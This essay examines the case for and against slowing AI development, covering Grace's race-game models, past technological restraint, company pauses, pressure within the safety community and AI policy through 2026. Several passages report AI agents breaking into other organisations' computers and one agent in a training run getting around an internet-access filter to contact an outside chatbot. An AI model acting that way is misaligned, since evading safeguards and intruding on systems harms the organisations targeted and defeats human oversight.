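Better safety research can also encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers that build up during a delay, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A developer who would refuse to launch at a risk of 30 per cent might therefore go ahead once new techniques had reduced it to 15, and everyone else would then face a risk they had previously avoided.

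### Grace's race games

These calculations assume humanity can choose when to build advanced AI. People who call AI unstoppable reply that it can't, because if careful developers stop, reckless ones or a rival country will build it first. Grace tested this reasoning in 2022 with simple game-theory models.

Two players each own ten units of property. Building a powerful AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, and if both build, neither takes anything. However, if anyone builds, there is a probability x that the AI destroys everything and both players lose their ten units. A player's expected gains and losses are:

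| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10x | 9 − 20x |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

For example, a player who builds alone pays one unit, gains ten with probability 1 − x and loses ten with probability x, which comes to 9 − 20x. Grace works through the case where x is 0.5, but the same table gives an answer for every value. If the other player builds, building is better as long as −1 − 10x is more than −10, which means that x is below 0.9. If the other player holds back, building is better as long as 9 − 20x is more than 0, so x must be below 0.45. That gives three situations:

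- If x is below 0.45, each player does better to build, whatever the other does.
- If x is between 0.45 and 0.9, each does better to copy the other.
- If x is above 0.9, neither should ever build.

The claim that a race is inevitable fits only the lowest range. Even there, both players would gain from an enforceable agreement, because when x is 0.1 each loses two units if both race and none if both hold back. In the middle range, holding back requires some trust but no sacrifice. A player should hold back if the probability that the other will is greater than 0.9/x − 1. That means being more than 80 per cent sure when the risk is 50 per cent, and more than 50 per cent sure when it is 60 per cent. Inspections could supply some of that confidence.

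Grace says she made up the numbers in her games, and her choice to count extinction as no worse than losing to the rival matters a good deal. If she set the loss from extinction at 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 0.45 to about 0.08. The upper one would stay at 0.9, because a player who holds back still dies if the other player's AI destroys everything. So a government that feared extinction far more than defeat would have good reason to stop if its rival also stopped, but could still race if it expected the rival to continue.

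The players may also disagree about x. A player who puts it at 5 per cent will build in any case, and a rival who puts it at 60 per cent is then better off building too. One confident developer can therefore draw worried ones into a race. The game exaggerates this a little, because it assumes that a second builder adds no danger, when in practice it could make both of them hurry.

Grace also tried a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and winning. In one example, an AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the other player puts no effort into safety. The cautious player's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because half of its safety work also benefits the other player. With other numbers, racing is better. Grace admits that her models are probably not very good,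 but they show that having a rival does not by itself make racing the best choice.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace also answers claims of inevitability with history, listing valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed a great deal for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

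Penicillin is a weak comparison for AI today because no company in the 1930s was earning billions from it and spending the money on the next version. Grace published her essay in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and far more money is at stake now.

Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies resemble AI in that they might give a country an advantage, yet hardly anyone pursues them. Grace notes that countries reached similar policies without any explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. But a government that wanted more talented citizens would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, while a new AI system can bring in money or help an army within months. Most people also find cloning repugnant, which makes a ban popular, while they use AI every day.

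The moratorium on recombinant DNA research resembles a pause more closely. In the 1970s, scientists who had begun to combine genes from different organisms stopped some of their experiments, met at Asilomar in California, and then worked under guidelines that prohibited certain kinds of research. They ended the pause because they had agreed on precautions that made it reasonable to continue. But they were mostly academics in a small field, and none of them risked losing a market worth billions by stopping. It is also easier to write rules for containing a bacterium, whose needs biologists understand fairly well, than for containing an AI that might try to escape.

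Nuclear weapons are the best example of restraint over something that governments badly want. Several countries have built them, but many others that could have built them have not. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium and large plants. For now, the most advanced AI also needs things that inspectors could find, such as scarce chips and large data centres. The comparison gets weaker if better methods let people build dangerous systems with much less hardware. Grace also mentions that Leo Szilard and other physicists kept some of their research secret to avoid helping Nazi Germany. This shows that scientists can slow a rival down, though their own side went on to build the bomb.

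One of her examples would also support More's argument. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a good vaccine, but if they would have, the ban caused the kind of unnoticed deaths More complains about.

Grace chose examples of technologies that people did slow down. A list of failed attempts might be longer, so her list can't show how likely an attempt is to succeed, but it does refute the claim that people always develop whatever is valuable. She also quotes a more careful version of that claim from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows unless research stops altogether. That could be true even if people delayed a particular capability for decades.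 Grace thinks that a delay of a couple of years could be useful, because safety researchers would keep working and politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their training for at least two weeks in the summer of 2026 over safety concerns. This is good evidence against the idea that competition makes any voluntary pause impossible, but much weaker evidence that the world could pause AI development for years. Each company halted only part of its work and could restart when it chose, so neither pause tested what happens when a rival uses a long pause to overtake the company that stopped.

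Bostrom calls this kind of pause "burning lead". A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety and still be first. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. If making a superintelligence safe takes thirty years, as Yudkowsky has suggested it might, a company pausing alone could provide only a tiny part of that time.

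Governments could make a pause longer, but Bostrom thinks they could also make it worse. A moratorium with an exemption for national security would move the work into military laboratories, where the public could see less of it. One that stopped training while chips and algorithms kept improving would build up what he calls an "overhang". For example, if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, developers who resumed training after six years could use eight times as much for the same money. The next systems might then be far more capable than the last ones anyone had tested. Slower, continuous progress would have let people learn from the systems in between.

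Grace is less worried about clumsy rules. She thinks ignorant regulation already works well enough when the aim is only to slow down a broad area of activity. But a rule that held up medical software while exempting the largest training runs would increase deaths during the delay and do little to reduce the risk.

They also disagree about whether a pause would end. Grace finds it hard to take seriously the fear that AI research would never restart. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might decide on each planned launch date to wait a little longer, and he compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that one dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion could keep postponing the launch. The condition discussed earlier, that advocates of delay should say in advance what would count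 as safe, would help, although he warns that such criteria may be hard to write precisely.

A temporary agreement between the leaders best fits the middle range of Grace's game. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Neither would have to trust the other's intentions. The agreement would work only as long as nobody outside it was close behind.

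Openly published models make a pause harder. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot recall the copies, and other people can keep modifying and running them throughout a pause. This matters less if the published models are too weak to be dangerous and making them much stronger would still take a huge data centre, because inspectors could watch the data centres. It matters more as methods improve. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2022 that people could not just "decide not to build AGI", because suitable chips were everywhere and knowledge of algorithms kept spreading. He thought that if the leading developers held back, weaker ones would build it later unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

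The halt that he and Soares now propose is meant to deal with this by covering computing hardware and research on algorithms as well as the training of large systems. That would close some of the gaps, but it could require the kind of surveillance that Kurzweil and More objected to when Joy proposed relinquishment. Inspecting large data centres need not intrude much on ordinary life, but if a dangerous system could one day run on a home computer, enforcing the halt would mean watching what people did at home.

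## Social pressure among researchers and in AI companies

Grace's impression was that before 2022 hardly anyone in AI safety tried to slow AI down, even though many of them thought it might kill everyone. In her sketch of the history, people spend a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, give up, and then dismiss asking others to stop as hopelessly ambitious. People writing in 2022 gave several explanations for why so few had tried to slow AI down, only one of which was fear of looking like a Luddite.

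### Friends, enemies and Luddites

In an August 2022 post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more powerful. He considered whether safety advocates should behave more like environmentalists. They might lobby for burdensome rules, or just "glare a little" at a friend who took a job making AI more capable.

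Grace summarises his reasons for disliking the idea. Two were the familiar objections that reckless developers would win the race and that worldwide coordination looked extremely difficult. He also thought that campaigning would betray the developers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helped ensure that companies took safety seriously. Only the last reason involves social pressure, and it is also partly practical, because developers who feel attacked may stop listening.

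Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought regulation would fail because voters and politicians like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He added that trying to regulate would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". This is the clearest evidence from the period that someone saw being called a Luddite as a drawback of asking for a slowdown. But Byrnes gave his reasons openly and also had another argument against regulation, so there is no sign that he wanted a slowdown and was afraid to say so.

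Grace also listed eight motives she had met or suspected behind the arguments. Some people hoped that AI would come soon enough to save their own lives, as many transhumanists do. Others found the problem of building a mind too interesting to leave alone, or disliked getting in the way of someone else's project. Some thought of sabotage or terrorism when they heard "slow down AI", and dropped the subject. People grateful for what technology had done could find it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic, but connected it with the fear of seeming uncooperative and with those images of antisocial tactics.

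Many people also had serious arguments against slowing down. Like Bostrom, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that advanced AI could help against other dangers. Some people wanted to save any delay until dangerous systems were close. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We can prevent progress* has "no faith whatsoever" that government red tape would spare safety research, and suspects it might slow that work the most. People with these views would have avoided a campaign even if nobody had used the word "Luddite".

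When Grace argued with people about this in person, they tended to move towards her view. Her arguments may have convinced them, or they may have half agreed already and needed to hear a respected colleague say it first. Her essay describes how the second could happen. Strong norms about what people may say can survive even if few people believe in them, because anyone who fails to enforce them risks punishment too. She was explaining how public disapproval might one day restrain AI developers, but the same mechanism could have kept people from discussing her own topic.

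### From taboo to campaign

After the pause letter appeared in March 2023, asking for a slowdown was no longer unusual. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and a background in effective altruism, now runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the group had expected to spend much of its time protesting outside company offices, but now mainly helps voters talk to their representatives. She had just moved from San Francisco to Washington, and described "kind of an exodus" from the world of technology insiders to work on government.

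Elmore also names and criticises individuals who work at AI companies or, in her view, excuse those who do. This makes some of her supporters uneasy. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the host, a member of PauseAI US, says he pushes back when she psychoanalyses people. He also asks whether her approach alienates allies for little benefit.

Pressure against speeding up AI had also become strong in places. In *casebash's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, casebash condemned people who had left a forecasting organisation to make money from the AI boom, calling this "a massive burning of the commons". Forecasting groups benefit from hiring people who are less worried about AI, casebash argued, but others will share information with these groups only if they trust those employees not to use it to speed up AI. In casebash's view, the case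 for funding the organisation they had left was now much weaker. The risk of losing funding would give such groups a reason to hire only people who are already worried, which would probably make their forecasts less reliable.

### Studies of the safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most detailed academic study of these circles. It examines four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Because these members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach well beyond the community.

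Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models to make them safer. This path helps to explain why the critics and developers Alexander describes went to the same parties, and it suggests that a newcomer could pick up the community's opinion on slowing AI along with its reading list. Most academic fields also have favourite books, shared funders and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues mostly leave out parallel communities, so they cannot say whether this one is unusually conformist.

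According to Ahmed and colleagues, large grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund in 2022 helped the community's ideas reach the mainstream. In a field with few donors, researchers may hold back criticism they think the donors would dislike, even if nobody tells them to. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that traces the field's funding, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. A researcher who offends one donor now has more funders to turn to, though start-up investors may not welcome calls for a slowdown either.

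Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual world, escaping some of academia's faults but perhaps losing some of its strengths. This may also have kept others out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) warns that treating safety as a matter of human extinction could exclude researchers who work on it for other reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened 2,783 papers and reviewed 383, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group of reviewed papers dealt with systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases.

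The review's search terms included "robust", which favours papers on robustness, and it excluded forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion about extinction takes place. It still shows that many people do safety research without any interest in extinction. Such researchers would find the label "doomer" embarrassing, and might avoid the words "AI safety" altogether to escape it.

Critics of the industry also complain of pressure. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists seems to constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes them as saying that the power to shape debate about AI cannot be named inside the field. If they are right, a computer scientist might have trouble publishing a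 paper on corporate power for reasons unrelated to Luddites or extinction.

Interviews can reduce this kind of pressure but not remove it. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts to reason for themselves instead of deferring to others, and asked what mistakes the safety community had made. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a LessWrong post about the study, objected that the great majority of them worked for AI companies or belonged to the circle around Open Philanthropy, then the field's main funder. These people know the field well, but they have more to lose than most if they offend others in it.

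Surveys are more useful here, because people can answer anonymously. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 18 per cent on average, with a median of 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says 1,489 people answered, about a tenth of those AI Impacts contacted. Worried people may have been more likely to reply.

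In an earlier survey, in 2023, AI Impacts also asked 2,778 researchers whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and the respondents disagreed with one another. If ridicule had been silencing a large majority in favour of a slowdown, that majority should have appeared in the survey, and it did not. A smaller group could still have been keeping quiet. Researchers could measure this by asking some people the question anonymously and others by name, then comparing the answers.

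### Five pressures inside companies

People who work for an AI company have other reasons to keep quiet besides ridicule. Each of these pressures would probably lead to somewhat different behaviour:

| Pressure | What a worried employee would probably do |
|---|---|
| Fear of a label | Speak frankly in private or anonymously, but more mildly in public |
| Pay | Speak more freely after leaving or giving up shares |
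| Confidentiality | State opinions but leave out what they saw at work |
| Friendship | Criticise the industry but spare their colleagues |
| Rivalry | Admit the danger openly, but keep building until competitors stop too |

One person can be under several of these pressures at once, and may respond to more than one of them with the same action. Leaving a company, for example, often lets someone escape both ridicule from colleagues and the risk of dismissal.

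The clearest evidence about confidentiality and pay comes from 2024. That May, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, people who left and then criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not enforce this. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies to promise not to retaliate and to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, probably more out of concern for their jobs than fear of being called Luddites.

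In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and initially published 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

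Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some employees hold such views and can express them, but not how many others share them or keep quiet. Former employees may also remember their earlier silence in a flattering way, since it is easier to blame a contract or a boss than to admit that they enjoyed the work.

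The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from speaking. He thinks they do this mostly through "cultural pressure" but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. SMARTmania's account fits this, since the only person from Anthropic in the series had already left. Mowshowitz concludes that the warnings can't be marketing, because a company that wanted the publicity would not restrain its staff. His argument is reasonable, but a company might like its chief executive to talk about extinction in general and still not want an engineer to describe a recent failed safety test.

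### Coxon and his colleagues

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes the passage. Fear of being labelled anti-technology would produce this behaviour, but so would fear of sounding like a crank, which is more likely what "sound sensible" refers to. An executive may have that fear without worrying about seeming anti-technology.

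The label "doomer" may have made some people hesitate, but it did not stop Coxon, who had mixed feelings about it. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "the word doom is kind of silly". Elsewhere he said that if a doomer is someone who thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing, then "I'm definitely a doomer".

Coxon also risked no Anthropic shares by speaking out, because staff receive their first shares after six months and he left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since some people suspect that frightening predictions are a way to make AI look powerful and attract investors. Owning shares can thus make people doubt an employee's motives, whether the employee stays quiet or warns of danger. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat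 its competitors, but feared that competition would force it to do so later.

Coxon's life shows how closely people worried about AI are connected to those building it. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read *Superintelligence* at school and later mixed with rationalists in London. Guests at parties in his building included Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's testing of models for threats to national security. Three of the six members of Coxon's International Mathematical Olympiad team went to work for AI companies. Another member of the team, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and wrote that "we may not survive this".

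These friendships did not all encourage silence. While Coxon was at OpenAI, a friend tried to persuade him to stop training new models because the work might endanger the world. He carried on, assuming governments would coordinate a slowdown if they needed one. Robert O'Callahan wrote that he "loved the people" at Google, but he resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

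AI boosters called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a profile the Hindustan Times carried, that he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. Those advocates quickly spread his message, and some of them work for groups whose funders have links to effective altruism. Their help explains part of the attention he received, but it is weak evidence against his sincerity, because people who agree with a warning naturally pass it on.

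Other researchers soon supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He also said that current models do not threaten extinction and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe (IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

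Mowshowitz calls this a "preference cascade", in which people reveal an opinion they had hidden once they see others do so. That may be part of the explanation, but some of these people were probably also responding to new evidence. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Christiano's "now" suggests that he had changed his mind recently. The fear of extinction was also already public. The heads of the leading companies had signed the 2023 statement about it, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent.

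Coxon made the less familiar accusation that his employers were behaving irresponsibly, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best". An employee can apparently say that AI might kill everyone and keep his job. He may find it harder to say that his own company should stop, or he may not think it should. Someone at Anthropic might honestly believe that the world is safer with the company in the race, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish that belief from loyalty.

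### Do safety researchers serve the race?

Elmore rejects that defence. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira. She accuses the company's safety researchers of trying to reach a world of superintelligent AI safely while ignoring who will control it and whether other people want it. She argues that anyone who cared about the passengers on a train with no brakes would stop it first and decide later whether to restart it. She also suspects that many people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company will win and perhaps "bring in the singularity".

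Researchers defend their work at AI companies in several ways. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports another argument, that nobody can learn to make advanced AI safe without access to it, just as engineers cannot fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Coxon says many people at Anthropic believe they have to build superintelligence themselves, despite the risk, because no other company would act responsibly. He calls this a "hubristic gamble".

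Elmore's remark about shares has the same weakness as Verdon's theory that everyone who wants caution really wants control, because it relies on a claim about people's motives. Her argument about the train is stronger in this respect. A safety team that makes a dangerous model just safe enough to release could help the company go faster, whatever the team's members intend. But if the company would have released the model anyway, the team has made everyone a little safer. Deciding which case applies requires knowing what the company would have done without the team.

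Some people have resigned because they no longer believed that staying helped. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left in 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Departures are also ambiguous evidence. Each one adds to public knowledge but removes someone who might have objected at the next internal meeting, and not all of them concern extinction. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that, according to NDTV, permitted "killer drones".

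### The dropped pledge and the pauses

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Competition explains this change much better than ridicule does. The company did not have to deny that AI was dangerous to make the change, and it had kept warning about the danger.

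In July, hundreds of employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a slowdown. The number of signatures suggests that the fear of labels had weakened since Grace described the taboo in 2022, at least for people in a large group. A joint letter reduces the risk to each signatory, because a company cannot easily punish hundreds of people at once.

The partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came soon afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on training its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations'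 computers, so the companies also had legal and commercial reasons to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI began to release its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting the large training run.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The essay is consistent with the February decision, though it may look like a reversal. Both times Anthropic was unwilling to slow down much by itself, and in September Amodei asked the others to slow down too.

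Irving thinks this is not enough. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Coxon similarly complained that at Anthropic he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead. Competition can limit what a company is able to do and also give it an excuse, and a company that believes it is the most responsible developer will always have a reason to think that stopping would make things worse.

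Later in September OpenAI paused again. An agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use in which those models operated other software. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

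## Effects on lobbying and government policy

In 2023 the American government seemed to be heading towards binding rules on AI. In an essay in September 2026, Amodei asked governments to help slow AI down, but later that month the American government signed an accord with six companies that let the companies police themselves. Accelerationists say that safety advocates had gained far too much influence by 2023, and that their own campaign corrected this.

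### Safety advocates in Washington and London

Safety advocates had influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another non-profit, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Later that month President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government gave an AI taskforce £100 million and made Ian Hogarth its chair. Hogarth, an investor, had just published an essay asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". That November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) recounts that 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged there that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

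Andreessen told interviewers in late 2024 that Biden officials had advised him that spring not to bother with AI start-ups, because the government meant to leave the technology to two or three large companies and control them closely. He said this helped persuade him to support Donald Trump. This is his own account of private conversations, and Biden's executive order was much milder than the plan he described. It made companies report their tests but gave officials no power to block a model.

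A small group did have unusual access, but it had obtained few binding limits by the time its opponents organised. Whether its access was excessive depends partly on how real the danger was and partly on what it is compared with, since technology companies had been lobbying both governments for many years.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and accelerationists online immediately blamed "doomers" and "decels". Within five days Altman had returned and three of the four directors who dismissed him had left the board.

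Altman's return can be explained without ideology, because employees had reasons to want him back whatever they thought of decels. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the directors never gave them a detailed reason for the dismissal.

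In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The new board had commissioned the review, but the conclusion agrees with what a person familiar with the old board's thinking told Dodds. By the time the summary was published, accelerationists had been using the episode for months as an example of what happens when people who fear extinction hold power. The episode probably did more to damage effective altruism's reputation than to decide who ran OpenAI.

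### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In its final form it would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The plans would have had to address disasters such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

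The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which helped opponents present it as a doomers' project. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think-tanks. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups. But other opponents had different reasons. The law would have applied to Google, Meta and OpenAI, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers would stop publishing their models if they could be held liable for other people's use of them. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

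Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill could give people "a false sense of security", because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous or consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. His complaint that the bill overlooked some dangerous models suggests that he did not consider caution a form of Luddism. He may have chosen arguments that safety advocates would find hard to attack, but the industry's importance to California is enough to explain why he wanted arguments against the bill.

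The opponents of SB 1047 delayed legislation by a year and got a weaker law. Exactly a year after vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits and shutdown requirement.

### From "safety" to "action" and "security"

The summit after Bletchley, held in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation to the agenda alongside safety. France called the next one, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that safety rules requested by a large company may serve the company more than the public. Andreessen had made the same argument in his June 2023 essay.

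The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The French government had chosen the summit's name before Trump won the November 2024 election, so Vance did not cause the change of theme. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and France had its own leading AI company, Mistral, to promote.

A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute still kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and that July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. That June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’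 draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept the institute's agreements to test unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In both countries, then, the name changed more than the work did. Stronger language has since returned elsewhere. In September 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup* recorded that 20 governments and the European Union had adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026).

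### What AI executives wrote

Pérez-Urbina studied whether the people who run and fund AI companies had changed their language too. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. He collected essays, opinion articles and book chapters by 19 leading executives and investors from 2017 onwards, then chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

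He labelled individual sentences as for or against the doctrine, gave each label a weight of one or two, and added up the points per 1,000 words. Each text then received two scores:

adherence = points for − points against

balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ both totals together

Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, each with a weight of two, and four that overrate efficiency, each with a weight of one. These total 16 points, or eight per 1,000 words. If dismissive replies to critics add two points per 1,000 words, and statements against the doctrine come to five, the essay has an adherence of 5 (10 minus 5) and a balance of 0.33 (5 out of 15). Balance ranges from 0, when the text is completely one-sided, to 0.5, when the two sides are equal.

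The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's essays adhered to it most, and a speech by Amodei about Anthropic's safety policy adhered least. Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged some risk and then justified it or offered a solution, often a technical one. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risk. Five of the seven authors scored higher for adherence in their later text. Pichai, for example, explained in 2020 why Google thought governments should regulate AI, and wrote in 2025 about "a golden age of innovation".

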